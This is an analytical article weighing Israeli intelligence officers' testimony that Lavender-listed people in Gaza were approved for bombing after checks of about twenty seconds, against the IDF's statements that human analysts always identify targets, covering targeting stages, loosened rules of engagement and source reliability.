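# Israeli officers' accounts of approving Lavender-marked people in Gaza within seconds, and the military's denial

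## How Israel chose people to bomb before and after 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023, armed groups led by Hamas, the Palestinian movement that ruled the Gaza Strip, attacked southern Israel, killed about 1,200 people and took roughly 250 hostages. Israel's military, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), began bombing Gaza the same day. Its air strikes targeted tunnels, rocket launchers and buildings, as well as specific people whom Israeli intelligence believed to be members of the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller allied group.

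In *‘Lavender’* (+972 Magazine, April 2024), the journalist Yuval Abraham published six Israeli intelligence officers' accounts of how the IDF chose people to bomb in the first weeks of the war. They said that a software tool named Lavender supplied the names and that one officer spent about twenty seconds on each, only to check that it belonged to a man. The IDF (2024) rejects this in a paper on its data tools, last updated in October 2026. It says that a human analyst always identifies the target and that no tool can be the sole basis for doing so.

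+972 Magazine is an Israeli-Palestinian news site. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) described its leading journalists as independent and left-leaning. +972 carried out the investigation with Local Call, its Hebrew-language sister site. Unit 8200, the IDF's signals intelligence division, collects phone calls, messages and other electronic traffic. It built or ran the software at issue.

The officers and the IDF disagree about what Lavender is. The officers said it scores almost everyone in Gaza on how likely they are to belong to an armed group, and Human Rights Watch (2024) describes it similarly. The IDF calls it a database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence, and denies that it is a list of people whom the military may attack.

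The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), a separate tool that suggests buildings and other objects as targets, is less disputed, but the boundary between it and Lavender may be less clear in practice. Elizabeth Dwoskin's investigation for The Washington Post in December 2024 described the Gospel as an umbrella system that takes in the estimates of many other algorithms.

### From a name to a bomb

No two published accounts divide the process in the same way. +972 Magazine counts six stages, starting with Lavender and ending with the bombing. The IDF draws one main line, between identifying a target and deciding to strike it. Kingsley (2024), in *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, an investigation with colleagues at The New York Times, follows the work as soldiers described it. Put together, the accounts give roughly this sequence:

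1. Nomination. An analyst, a human source or a piece of software puts a person forward as a possible member of an armed group. Someone whom Lavender lists, or scores highly enough for the IDF to consider attacking, is a "marked person" in what follows.
2. Identity check. A human decides whether the person really is a member. Under the IDF's rules an analyst makes this decision and an authorised intelligence officer has to approve it.
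3. Location. Intelligence staff work out where the person is, mostly from his phone. One tool, "Where's Daddy?", alerts them when he enters a given place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the IDF uses a tool with this function but could not establish how it works.
4. Collateral damage estimate. Officers forecast how many civilians the strike will kill or injure. In the most careful version they hacked the target's phone to hear who was near him, or traced the phones of everyone known to have lived in the building, which could take more than an hour. Early in the war, when the target was of low rank, they often had no time for either.
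5. Strike approval. A commander decides whether to attack this target, at this place and time, and weighs the expected civilian harm against the military gain.
6. Strike. An aircraft releases the bomb, sometimes hours after anyone last checked where the target was.

The twenty seconds reported by an officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. were for the identity check. B. said that once he had confirmed that a marked person was male, there was permission to bomb him, "subject to an examination of collateral damage", so at least one more stage came before the bombing. The summary at the top of the magazine's article less precisely gives twenty seconds for each target "before authorizing a bombing". Readers could easily take this to mean that the whole decision took twenty seconds, but B.'s own words do not support that reading.

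The stages also did not always follow a fixed order. Kingsley describes a common method in which software compared a phone's position with its owner's home address. When the two roughly matched, the system flagged the owner's calls, and Arabic-speaking soldiers listened to them to judge whether they had found a wanted militant. Units that used this method partly combined locating the man with confirming who he was.

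### The procedure before the war

Advanced militaries prepare targets in peacetime, and the IDF keeps its own in what it calls a target bank. Schmitt and Merriam, two American specialists in the law of war, studied the practice at the IDF's invitation. *The Tyranny of Context* (2015), their paper, describes the bank as a master list of targets that planners develop in advance for wars they expect to fight. According to The Washington Post, Unit 8200's list tied each target to exact coordinates, down to a particular tunnel or the floor of an apartment building.

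The target bank held both places and people, and the people were mostly senior. +972 Magazine reported that the IDF used to use "human target" to mean a senior military operative whom its lawyers would allow it to kill at home even with civilians around. There were a few dozen. For each one, an officer went through a process known as "incrimination", in which he cross-checked the evidence that the man was a senior member of the armed wing, found his address and contact details, and finally established when he was at home.

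The formal standard of proof was demanding. Three people familiar with the bank told The Washington Post that analysts had to confirm a finding with at least two independent sources and keep updating it. Five people said a senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate the proposed target before it entered the bank.

Schmitt and Merriam give the most detail on the lawyer's part. Legal officers worked through a checklist and marked each target "Approved", "Conditional" or "Not Approved". The military could attack a conditional target only in certain circumstances, for example a bridge at night, when civilians were not using it. Lawyers could refuse approval if they thought there was too little information to conclude that a house was serving a military purpose, and commanders could not overrule them. An approved target stayed in the target bank until the decision to strike. Intelligence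 staff were then supposed to verify again that the target was where they thought and still lawful, and to keep watching for civilians until the weapon was released.

*IDF Conduct of Operations during the 2014 Gaza Conflict*, a chapter of Israel's official report on that war, describes a similar routine for buildings. Staff compiled a "Target Card" containing the intelligence, aerial photographs, expected military gain and a binding legal opinion. A senior commander could then approve, suspend or cancel the attack. The chapter's example card is for an arms cache and planning site in the house of a senior Islamic Jihad commander.

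These sources describe how the system was meant to work. Schmitt and Merriam relied on what the IDF chose to show and tell them, and they note that it was reluctant to reveal its exact decision procedures. Nobody outside the military has published an audit of how often analysts had two sources. Still, the accounts are consistent even though they come from people with different sympathies, and neither the IDF nor its critics seem to dispute their main points.

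The careful routine applied only to planned strikes. For targets that appeared suddenly during fighting, the ground forces used small "attack cells" that decided in real time, usually without a lawyer advising on the individual strike. Former military lawyers told Schmitt and Merriam that in some past conflicts the IDF had run out of most of its planned targets in the first days, and almost everything it hit after that was unplanned. Noah Sylvia, an analyst at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, says this experience is why the IDF built up a bank of targets. In Arab News' *How Israel’s use of AI in Gaza has transformed warfare*, he puts its size at tens of thousands of targets, while Kingsley writes of hundreds of militants and locations. They may be counting different things, since fully researching a person takes far more work than suggesting an object,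 but it is hard to say because the bank's contents are secret.

### The order of 7 October

Kingsley found that at 1 p.m. on the day of the attack, the military leadership issued an order expanding who the IDF could bomb and how many civilians it could put at risk. Earlier campaigns in Gaza had concentrated on senior commanders, weapons stores and rocket launchers. Officers could now also target the lowest-ranking fighters and strike them at home among relatives and neighbours. Previously, officers could have struck them only when they were alone outside. Targets also included lookouts, and money changers whom the IDF suspected of handling Hamas funds.

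The order moved strike approval down to mid-ranking officers, who could now risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. In previous wars with Hamas, officers had approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt. Sometimes they could risk five civilians, and rarely ten or more. A second order, late on 8 October, allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total, and the military removed that limit two days later.

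The evidence for this change is strong. The New York Times reviewed military records, checked the orders with officers who knew their contents, and interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, over 25 of whom had helped to vet, approve or strike targets. Eight months earlier, officers had described much the same shift to +972 Magazine. They said every member of Hamas's armed wing became a human target, whatever his rank, and two of them said the IDF would accept killing 15 or 20 civilians to hit one junior operative. The IDF acknowledged to The New York Times that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October, but maintained that its methods followed the law. A senior officer explained that the leadership believed Israel faced an existential threat and feared an invasion by Hamas's allies in Lebanon.

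Shaldan al-Najjar was a senior commander in Islamic Jihad. When the IDF struck his home in August 2014, it first telephoned neighbours and then dropped a small warning projectile on the roof, and everyone escaped, including al-Najjar. On 10 October 2023 it bombed the house where he was visiting his siblings, without warning. His brother told Kingsley that the strike killed al-Najjar and 20 members of his extended family, including a two-month-old baby. The case shows that the IDF had also loosened the precautions it took after identifying a target. It isn't evidence about whether the IDF identified people correctly, because al-Najjar was the kind of man the old target bank was meant to list.

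Israel's existing legal position already allowed it to target junior fighters. In *Inside IDF Targeting*, published by Articles of War in October 2023, Merriam explained that Israel regards Hamas's armed wing as an organised armed group and holds that it may attack any member for membership alone. On this view, a cook or driver in the armed wing would be as lawful a target as a battalion commander. The order changed how far the IDF was prepared to act on that position, and how much harm to people nearby it would accept.

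Making membership alone enough to target a man also made it far more important to check whether he was in fact a member. Intelligence services follow a brigade commander for years, but B. told +972 Magazine that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, so the IDF often did not know who they were.

### An empty bank and a longer list

Eleven officers and officials told Kingsley that the air force went through much of its bank of researched targets within days. Sylvia wrote in RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that the IDF then apparently shifted towards striking targets it found as it went along, which leaves less time to estimate civilian deaths.

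Hundreds of intelligence officers at several bases now had to find new targets. Five officers said that many were encouraged to propose a certain number a day. A few elite units had more time to look for top commanders, and other units concentrated on launch sites and ammunition. Most units, especially those attached to the infantry divisions preparing to invade, had to compile a much longer list in very little time. They mainly tried to locate tens of thousands of low-ranking militants. The IDF also writes that Hamas has tens of thousands of militants, and gives the large amount of information about them as a reason for using its data tools.

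The old method was too slow for such numbers. Aviv Kohavi, the IDF's chief of staff until early 2023, said that analysts produced 50 new targets a year in Gaza before the Gospel, and 100 a day with it. At 50 a year, ten thousand names would take two centuries. Kohavi was boasting about a new system and not talking specifically about people, so the figures deserve some caution, but even if they were off by a factor of ten, the old procedure would have been far too slow for a war the IDF was already fighting. The IDF had to shorten the list, slow the campaign or do less work on each name. The Washington Post reported that it relaxed the two-source rule, among other things.

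The IDF already had software for working faster. It says it first used the Gospel in operations in 2021, and The Washington Post dates the development of Lavender to 2020. +972 Magazine presents Lavender as a machine for the current war, which does not fit easily with that date, although its sources also said that the IDF had used Lavender earlier as an auxiliary tool. The order of 7 October gave Lavender a much larger role, at a time when the officers who were supposed to check its results had the least time to do so.

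The most permissive rules lasted about a month. From 5 November 2023, officers needed special permission to endanger more than ten civilians in a strike on a low-ranking militant who posed no imminent threat to Israeli infantry. By late January 2024, they needed it for nearly all strikes that put civilians at such risk, unless the target was one of Hamas's most senior commanders. The IDF considered junior operatives lawful targets throughout.

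## What the officers say they did

Abraham's article appeared on 3 April 2024, almost six months into the war. The six officers he interviewed had all served in it and worked directly with software that picked people to attack. They told him that in the first weeks the army relied almost completely on Lavender and treated its results much as if a human had made the decision.

### The six witnesses

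+972 Magazine refers to five of the six by letter, A. to E., and says little about their jobs. A. was an officer in a target operation room. B., a senior officer, also served in one and used Lavender himself. C. worked with several automated programs. The article says only that D. and E. worked in intelligence and that the army called D. up immediately after 7 October.

Abraham added a few details later that month in an interview about his reporting, The New Yorker's *Inside Israel’s Bombing Campaign in Gaza* (2024). The army had called up all six officers after the attack, and all belonged to its intelligence directorate. One, presumably B, outranked the other five, who were not especially senior.

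The article quotes many statements without giving the source's letter. One source had worked with the data science team that trained Lavender, another had personally authorised the bombing of hundreds of homes, and another had added about 1,200 people to the system that tracked them to their houses, on his own initiative, because the number of attacks had dropped. These could be one, two or three people, and any of them could be B, so the number of quotations does not show the number of witnesses. The magazine had good reason to leave this unclear, since Abraham said the officers would go to prison if he revealed who they were.

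Abraham told The New Yorker that most of the six talked to him because they knew he was critical of the military and had criticisms of their own. Some had not been sure they would ever serve again, but reported for duty out of a sense of responsibility after the shock of 7 October. Later they felt the army was asking them to do things they couldn't justify. One described bombing a house with two families inside and then finding out the target wasn't there. He told Abraham he felt better knowing other people would hear about it. B. talked partly because he thought so much killing would help Hamas recruit for years to come, which would make Israelis less safe.

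Abraham described his sources as "shocked by committing atrocities" on Democracy Now!, an American news programme, but he distinguishes two types of source in *+972 and Local Call*, an article from the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN). Some are whistleblowers who want other Israelis to know what is going on, and others talk openly because they think everything the military does in this war is justified.

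Some of the six officers had mixed views of the bombing. A. objected to the number of civilians the army was prepared to kill, but said that killing any Hamas soldier was clearly legitimate. Another officer called the junior operatives "garbage targets", but thought it more ethical to bomb them than to topple evacuated tower blocks for deterrence. All six agreed to some degree with the IDF's complaint that Hamas fights from among civilians and has tunnels under hospitals and schools.

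### How the check got shorter

B. gave the fullest description of the identity check, and said it changed as the war went on. At first, he said, he and his colleagues checked that the machine had not made a mistake. The article does not explain what these checks involved or how long they took.

About two weeks into the war, according to the sources, the army gave general permission to adopt Lavender's lists, after intelligence staff had checked a random sample of several hundred people on them and judged the software right about 90 percent of the time. From then on, if Lavender rated someone as a militant, officers had to treat the rating more or less as an order. They did not need to find out why the software had chosen him or read the intelligence behind the choice.

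The only remaining check was whether the marked person was a man. The army assumed that the software had probably made a mistake if it marked a woman, because the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women. B. checked by listening to the person's voice, presumably on an intercepted call, and said it didn't take long to tell a man from a woman. He spent about twenty seconds on each of these "short checks" and did dozens every day. He thought he added nothing to the process "apart from being a stamp of approval".

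By briefly checking that a target was male, officers could catch one kind of mistake, such as when a man's phone had passed to his wife, but they could not confirm that a man was a militant, since most men in Gaza were not.

By B.'s numbers, the checks took up very little of his day. At twenty seconds each, 36 names take twelve minutes and 120 take forty. Over a ten-hour shift with no other work, he could have spent more than a quarter of an hour on each of 36 people. He must have had other duties, which the article does not list, so these figures do not prove that he had time to spare. But they give an idea of how much effort the short check saved. At B.'s pace, one person could have checked 37,000 names, the highest number the officers mention, in about 206 hours. Ten people could have done it in under three working days.

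The collateral damage estimate followed the short check, and the officers described it as largely automatic too. Software took the number of people who had lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents who had apparently fled. If half had fled, a house of ten counted as five. Officers then compared the result with a fixed limit for junior operatives.

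B. remembered the limit as fifteen in the first week, when he said they attacked almost without considering it. It then dropped to five, which made attacks very difficult because whole families were often at home, and later rose again. The estimate was therefore a second step that sometimes stopped attacks, but it assessed who else was in the house, not whether the man was a militant.

B. also said that at 5 a.m. the air force would bomb all the houses his unit had marked, and that "we didn't go through them one by one". Taken literally, this contradicts the accounts of officers briefly checking each name. He was most likely talking about the tracking stage, since he went on to say that a marked person became a target as soon as he was at home, but the article doesn't make this clear.

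### Who said what

The article has six witnesses, but few of its claims rest on all six. For the main ones it gives these sources:

| Claim | Who said it |
|---|---|
| Lavender marked some 37,000 people | Four sources |
| The army allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war | "The sources", no number given |
| For junior operatives, the only check was whether the target was a man | "Sources", no number given |
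| The check took twenty seconds, and one officer did dozens a day | B. alone |
| The army would accept up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior operative | Two sources, one for each figure |
| The army attacked junior operatives only with unguided bombs | Three sources |
| The army bombed a family's home when the target was not inside | Three sources, who said they witnessed such a case |

The best-supported number is 37,000, which B. called the peak number of "potential human targets". It is not a count of the people the IDF bombed, or even of those it was ready to bomb on any one day. B. said the figure changed all the time, depending on how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative. When the army used a broader definition, Lavender marked police officers and civil defence workers.

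More than one source described the rule that officers need only check that the target was a man, though the article gives no number. Abraham told The New Yorker that the rule applied "in certain areas of the I.D.F.", a limit that does not appear in the article. He also said that some of the more junior officers he spoke to found the rule so outrageous that, unlike B., they disobeyed it and checked a little more, because they knew civilians were on the list.

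The twenty-second figure comes from B. alone. It is his estimate of his own work, apparently given from memory. Many people nevertheless take it as a fact about the whole army, which is an easy mistake given the wording of the article's summary. According to the summary, one source said that human staff often served only as a "rubber stamp", and that normally "they would personally devote only about '20 seconds'" to each target. "They" could mean the one source, if the magazine was avoiding "he" or "she", or the staff in general. B.'s first-person account settles the question, but it comes much further down, and many readers will not have got that far.

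The Washington Times (2024) quoted the summary's sentence, including the words "One source stated". Truthdig's *Israel Using AI to Write Kill Lists in Gaza* turned it into a general statement that human personnel typically spent about twenty seconds on a target. The article has a figure from only one officer, which is not enough to establish what officers typically did.

Abraham's account has also become broader. In December 2025, in +972 Magazine's *PODCAST TRANSCRIPT*, he said that checking that the target was a man was the only supervision for many months, apart from the collateral damage limits. He did not repeat that this applied in certain areas. He had interviewed many more soldiers by then and may have had good reason to widen the claim, but he cited no new evidence for it in the interview. His April 2024 version is more careful and is the one to rely on for what the six officers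 said.

### The case for a short check

Some officers thought the short check made sense. One argued that verification was worth an intelligence officer's time when the target was a senior commander, but not when he was a junior militant. "In war, there is no time to incriminate every target", he said, so the army accepted Lavender's margin of error, including the risk of attacking someone by mistake. Another source said that this was the protocol, and that an officer might not know whether the machine was right about a particular person but knew that "statistically it's fine".

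This argument has some merit. Every army has a limited number of analysts, and investigating a foot soldier leaves them less time for brigade commanders and rocket crews. A traditional investigation of a man Israel had not tracked before the war might have taken days and still found little.

But the officer also described a choice. He said that "you don't want to invest manpower and time" in a junior militant, not that the IDF had none to invest. A hundred officers working ten hours a day could have spent an hour on each of 37,000 people in 37 days. The IDF had hundreds of officers looking for targets, and it only needed to check the people it was about to bomb. An hour may not be enough to establish whether a stranger belongs to Hamas, but it is 180 times as long as the 20 seconds B. says he took. Longer checks would have made the campaign against junior operatives slower or smaller, and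 the IDF evidently did not want either.

B. defended the method, saying that the machine had proven itself and that he trusted a statistical mechanism much more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". He said that everyone he worked with, including him, had lost people on 7 October, and that the machine "did it coldly", which made it easier.

A. and D. both used the word "revenge" to describe the atmosphere or the policy after the attack, and B. called the early mood vindictive. An analyst in that state might see militants everywhere. That is a good reason not to let him add names to a list, but a much weaker reason not to let him check a list made by a machine, because a checker can only remove names. Even the angriest soldier, approving every name, would have produced almost the same list as the short check did. A calmer colleague with time to read the intelligence might have removed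 some people who did not belong on it.

B. said officers were under constant pressure to find more targets ("They really shouted at us"), and that on days when too few people scored highly enough, the army attacked people with lower scores. Lavender calculated the scores, but people set the minimum score for an attack during the same weeks of anger.

### How far to trust the testimony

The Guardian published its own article about Lavender at the same time, but it relied on the same six officers, so it isn't independent confirmation. Fortune (2024) noted that +972 shared the officers' accounts with the Guardian, and The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, also treats the two reports as having the same sources. The Guardian did consider the accounts solid enough to publish under its own name, and it obtained a separate statement from the IDF. Kingsley and his colleagues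 did their own interviews. Their findings support the six officers' accounts of how far the IDF had loosened its rules, but they don't show how long B. spent on each name.

All six officers are anonymous, so outsiders cannot check where B. served, on which days he did the short check or whether his unit was typical. They have to rely on Abraham, who knows the officers' identities and openly opposes the war. He told +972 Magazine's podcast that he usually approaches sources himself and meets others through personal introductions. Interviews can last four to six hours, and most of what people tell him is not published, because he and his editors focus on exposing war crimes. When a quotation comes too close to the military's narrative, he adds context.

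None of this suggests that the reporter made anything up, but officers found this way aren't a representative sample. An officer who had carefully researched every name would have had less reason to talk to him and less chance of appearing in the article. The testimony is therefore much stronger evidence that the short checks happened than that they were usual.

For claims that rest only on testimony, Abraham's rule is to have at least three sources, often four or five, and more if the claim is serious. The 37,000 figure meets this standard. The rule about checking only that the target was a man may well meet it too, but the article doesn't give the number of sources. B.'s figure of twenty seconds doesn't meet it. That is defensible if the figure is read as B. presented it, as a description of his own work, but it is another reason not to treat the figure as an average.

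The article also had to go through Israel's military censor, as the law requires for new reporting on intelligence matters. On the podcast, Abraham said that an officer generally goes through an article over the phone, paragraph by paragraph, and says which lines or words to delete. Journalists may not reveal what the censor removed, or whether it removed anything. The censor's approval doesn't confirm that a story is true, because its job is to keep secrets from getting out. Censorship can also distort a true account, since a cut might remove a detail that would have made the army look worse or better. Abraham believes the reality is worse than what he can publish, though he calls this an intuition.

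The best reason to believe the officers is that they were describing their own part in killing people. The man who added 1,200 names to the tracking system said that it had made sense to him at the time, and that in retrospect it seemed a serious decision to have taken alone. He did not blame an order. People rarely invent such stories about themselves, especially when they could go to prison for telling them.

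This argument is limited because the officers spoke anonymously and so risked less than they would have under their own names. Some of what they said also makes them look less responsible. When B. says he was only a stamp of approval, he admits that he did not really check, but he also attributes the decision to the machine and to whoever told him to trust it. Someone troubled by what he had done might sincerely remember his role as smaller than it was.

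Two things still support B.'s account. He said that the twenty seconds applied to one stage and that an examination of collateral damage came afterwards, details that someone who wanted to shock would probably have left out. And the officers who defended the army's reliance on Lavender described much the same practice as those who condemned it.

Abraham has since collected more testimony. +972 Magazine's *‘NAZA’* introduces a documentary that he co-directed and the Guardian co-produced, which premiered in September 2026. The film draws on interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, who may include some of the original six.

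Responding to the film in i24NEWS's *IDF* (2026), a report by an Israeli news channel, a military official says that targeting has seven stages and that the people in the film all worked in the first, with no access to the later ones. He was talking about the film, not the 2024 article. If the same were true of the article's six officers, it would weaken what they said about how commanders approved strikes and how often bombs missed the man they were meant for. It seems unlikely to be true of all six, since one said he had personally authorised hundreds of bombings. Even without access to the later stages, B. would know how long he spent on his own part of the process.

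## What the Israeli military says

The IDF says that a trained person examines the intelligence on every target and that software only helps that person find and organise it. By the IDF's account, an officer who approved a target after checking only that the target was a man was breaking the rules. The IDF has described those rules in a series of statements since April 2024, mostly in reply to journalists, and its position has hardly changed.

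### The first replies

In a written reply to the Guardian's questions about Lavender, the IDF said its directives require analysts to "conduct independent examinations", in which they verify that a target meets the definitions in international law and any further limits in the directives. It denied using an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It said Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources.

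The IDF added that commanders weigh the military advantage and expected civilian harm for each target individually. It also said its policy on who counts as a lawful target had not changed during the war. That is compatible with the order of 7 October, which changed how far officers could act on the policy.

The Guardian's copy of the IDF's statement, *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), opens with a sentence that is missing from the IDF's website. In it, the IDF calls some of the claims in the newspaper's questions "baseless in fact" and says others "reflect a flawed understanding of IDF directives and international law". It does not say which claims it means in each case, so readers cannot tell whether the IDF thinks B. invented the twenty-second figure, misunderstood his orders, or neither.

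IDF spokesman Nadav Shoshani wrote on social media that week that "every intelligence target requires the approval of an intelligence officer and a field commander" (UPI, 2024). Including the analyst, three people have to agree before an aircraft takes off.

The IDF defended the quality of its targeting. It did not appear to deny that it was using digital technology to produce targets in large numbers, according to *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris.

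### The procedure as the IDF describes it

The IDF's fullest account is a paper on data tools that it first published on 18 June 2024. The paper summarises a standard operating procedure of the Intelligence Directorate, the branch all six officers belonged to. Every intelligence officer in the IDF must follow the procedure and learns it in training.

An analyst trained and authorised by the IDF to identify targets may use Lavender to find and connect intelligence about a person. But he must decide for himself whether that person belongs to an organised armed group or is taking a direct part in the fighting. An authorised intelligence officer must then approve his finding.

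Specialists from several professions then add their own assessments, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The commander must consider military, legal, humanitarian and policy matters. Even after he approves the target, staff must take feasible precautions and assess the expected civilian harm for that particular strike. The IDF stresses that the intelligence officers who identify targets never decide to attack them.

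The IDF writes that neither Lavender nor the Gospel can be the only basis for identifying a target, "regardless of how accurate they are". Under this rule, an analyst would have to review the evidence on each man Lavender lists, even if it were right 99 times out of 100. Some of the officers, however, defended the short check on statistical grounds.

B.'s method would clearly break this rule, since the listing was in effect his only basis for treating a man as a militant. His short check had a different purpose from the examination that the IDF describes.

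As designed, the procedure has many strengths. Lavender draws on intelligence that analysts have already gathered, assessed and categorised. Someone who uses it well should see more of the relevant material than he could find by hand, including material that counts against the suspicion. An analyst under pressure to produce names cannot order the bombing himself. One person decides that a man is a militant and another approves that decision, so somebody can be held responsible if the IDF kills the wrong man.

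The summary is less clear about what the analyst has to do. For the Gospel, the IDF writes that he independently examines the basis of each suggestion, using the sources behind it and further information "to the extent additional sources are relevant". He could apparently meet this requirement by only rereading the intelligence the software used. He might then notice that the software had misread something, but he would be unlikely to catch an error in the intelligence itself.

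The IDF gives no comparable description for Lavender. It says that a listing is not enough and that an analyst must assess "the available intelligence" before anyone can propose a target to a commander. The paper lists many types of source, from satellite images to captured documents, but gives no minimum amount of intelligence or number of sources. It does not mention the two-source rule that people familiar with the target bank described to The Washington Post.

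The Washington Times quoted another passage from the IDF's website, in which the IDF gives its goal for the Gospel as "a complete match between the machine's recommendation and the identification performed by a person". The IDF probably meant that it wanted software as good as an analyst. But a high rate of agreement can also mean that analysts have stopped disagreeing with the software, and an outsider could not tell which was true from the rate alone.

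The IDF last updated the paper on 19 October 2026, and the page does not list the changes. The central claims are older, because the IDF repeated them in nearly the same words in January 2025. Judging only by the wording, the questions and answers may be newer. One of them denies that the IDF uses AI that "independently selects targets", which closely resembles a sentence in a rebuttal the IDF issued less than three weeks before the update.

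### Replies to two American newspapers

In December 2024 the IDF responded to investigations by The Washington Post and The New York Times. It told The Washington Post, in a statement the NZ Herald reprinted with the article, that claims about its use of AI endangering lives were "off the mark". It said the tools had, if anything, reduced collateral damage and "raised the accuracy of the human-led process". The IDF has rarely made claims about the tools' results rather than the rules for using them, and it gave no figures that would let outsiders test this one.

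On 27 December the IDF (2024) answered The New York Times mainly by citing its directives, writing that its actions after 7 October "were all mandated by IDF directives and executed accordingly". The reply mentions "digital technologies" once, in passing, and does not mention Lavender.

A month later the IDF (2025) published a much longer reply, which included its most specific statement on the identity check. Three officers had told The New York Times that some units treated a man as a confirmed militant simply because Lavender listed him. The IDF responded that it was "currently unaware of such occurrences, which would constitute a breach of IDF protocols". It added that the officers might not have known about later oversight by commanders "that could have struck down" such cases.

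The IDF wrote that a superior "could" have overruled an analyst who relied on Lavender alone, which is weaker than saying that a superior would have. It raised this as a possibility it was unable to rule out, and it did not say that any commander had ever rejected a target for this reason. Whether commanders could have noticed the problem is a separate question.

The IDF's complaint about the evidence is partly reasonable, because it cannot question an officer whose name and unit it does not know. It also notes that only three of more than a hundred interviewees made the claim, and that the newspaper did not present it as a general trend. But that proportion doesn't show how common the practice was, because only a little over 25 of the interviewees had helped to vet, approve or strike targets, and presumably not all of them had worked with Lavender.

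The IDF can also check the claim in ways no newspaper can, because it concerned the IDF's own units during a fairly short period, and the IDF knows who ran their target rooms. "Currently unaware" could mean that it asked those people and found nothing, or that it had not asked. The reply mentions "appropriate supervisory mechanisms" but no inquiry into this particular claim.

The IDF was more forthcoming about the collateral damage estimate. The New York Times had reported that officers often lacked the time or resources for the more careful methods, and the IDF agreed that this happened in "certain phases of the conflict". It argued that this was legal because commanders are required to use the information reasonably available to them. It has not said whether the pace of the war also made officers cut short the identity check, which they were carrying out in the same weeks and under the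 same pressure.

### The response to *NAZA*

The film *NAZA*, named after the Hebrew military abbreviation for collateral damage, prompted a new round of denials in September 2026. On 11 September the IDF "categorically" rejected the allegations, which it knew from press reports, and said that only human personnel select targets and approve strikes. It also objected that nobody could verify whether the anonymous interviewees had served in the IDF, or in what role, and said that military orders require soldiers to report any violation of the law they witness.

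Three days later Brigadier General Effie Defrin, the IDF's spokesman, called the allegations "false and distorted", as reported in i24NEWS's *IDF Spokesperson rejects allegations in 'NAZA' film, calls for full screening* (2026). He was responding to a promotional clip, according to Israel National News' *IDF Spokesman slams film* (2026), and invited the filmmakers to show the IDF the whole film. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* reported that senior officers were considerably frustrated because they felt the filmmakers had shown their work to the world without giving the IDF a fair chance to respond.

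The IDF had still not received a copy of the film when it issued a detailed rebuttal on 1 October. According to i24NEWS's *The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts* (2026), the IDF relied on a representative who had attended a public screening, press reports and the filmmakers' statements. It complained that the film cites no military directives or records and gives no dates, locations or casualty figures for the strikes its witnesses describe.

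These are fair objections to a film that makes such serious accusations. The IDF can investigate a strike only if it knows which one the accuser means. But the complaint about not seeing the film does not apply to the officers' accounts from 2024. The IDF knew about those from the Guardian's questions and the published articles, and had more than two years to look into them before *NAZA* came out.

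Ben Kimon (2026), in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, quotes the rebuttal's seven points. Two are about identifying targets. The IDF said AI "has never independently selected targets to strike", and that only authorised intelligence officers identify them. It also repeated that Lavender is a database to assist analysts and does not contain targets approved for attack. Most of the other points are about civilian casualties. The IDF denied, for example, that its directives had ever automatically approved strikes that put a fixed number of civilians at risk.

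The IDF again argued mainly that the witnesses had seen only "limited, initial stages dealing with intelligence". Shapiro (2026) reported in *NAZA used Gaza war evidence from staff not fully qualified to testify* that the filmmakers had left out the planners who try to reduce civilian harm, the legal advisers who review strikes and the commanders who approve or reject them. This is a good reason to be careful with an intelligence soldier's account of a commander's reasoning. He may remember an early estimate of the civilians in a building and never learn that someone later postponed the strike until they had left. The IDF's argument gives much less reason to doubt his account of the identity check, which the IDF itself describes as intelligence work.

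The American Israelite's *IDF rejects ‘NAZA’ claims of deliberate targeting of Gaza civilians* reported that the IDF acknowledged mistakes in complex combat operations and said it had reviewed hundreds of incidents. The IDF has not said whether any of those reviews found that an analyst had mistaken a civilian for a militant.

### Defenders outside the IDF

Amy Neustein, who edits technical books on speech recognition and AI, defended Lavender in an opinion article published shortly after the film appeared, *On the AI-Driven Targeting System in Gaza* (2026). She argues that Israel had to fight quickly because Hamas was holding hostages and the United States and European governments were pressing it to finish. Analysts, she says, could not compare phone records, surveillance footage and facial recognition data fast enough to find tens of thousands of targets in weeks. Without automation, she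 writes, the IDF would have had to flatten whole areas instead of targeting individuals. She adds that people who select suspects by hand have prejudices too.

This is a serious argument for using software to search for suspects, but it does much less to justify the short check, because Lavender had already done the slow job of comparing sources before an officer saw a name. Reading the evidence on one man before bombing his house takes far less work than searching a whole population for him. Neustein also assumes that the only alternative was less precise bombing, and does not consider a smaller or slower campaign.

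Her article is also awkward for the IDF because she concedes much of what it denies. She calls Lavender "combatant-targeting" software that turns intelligence into "actionable targets", and she treats the automation of targeting as a fact that needs justifying. The IDF says that analysts did the targeting and Lavender helped them look things up, which would mean there was no automation to justify.

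Ynet's *IDF rejects NAZA claim it approved Gaza strike risking 500 civilian deaths* (2026) covered the IDF's post on X about the film, and the public debate that followed the post was mostly about strikes that went ahead. In a separate report, Israeli defence officials told Ynet that officers had also disqualified hundreds of potential targets during the approval stages, and that anyone in the process could halt a strike. If so, approval was not a formality. But the reasons they gave for stopping strikes were disproportionate civilian harm and the possible presence of hostages, not doubt about whether the target was really a militant.

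### Rules and practice

Most of the IDF's statements about the identity check describe what its rules require. Such statements can be perfectly true even if some units ignored the rules. The main ones compare with B.'s account as follows:

| What the IDF said | Rule or practice | Could B.'s account also be true? |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts must examine targets independently (April 2024) | Rule | Yes, if his unit did not follow the rule |
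| A listing in Lavender cannot be the sole basis for a target (June 2024 paper) | Rule | Yes, for the same reason |
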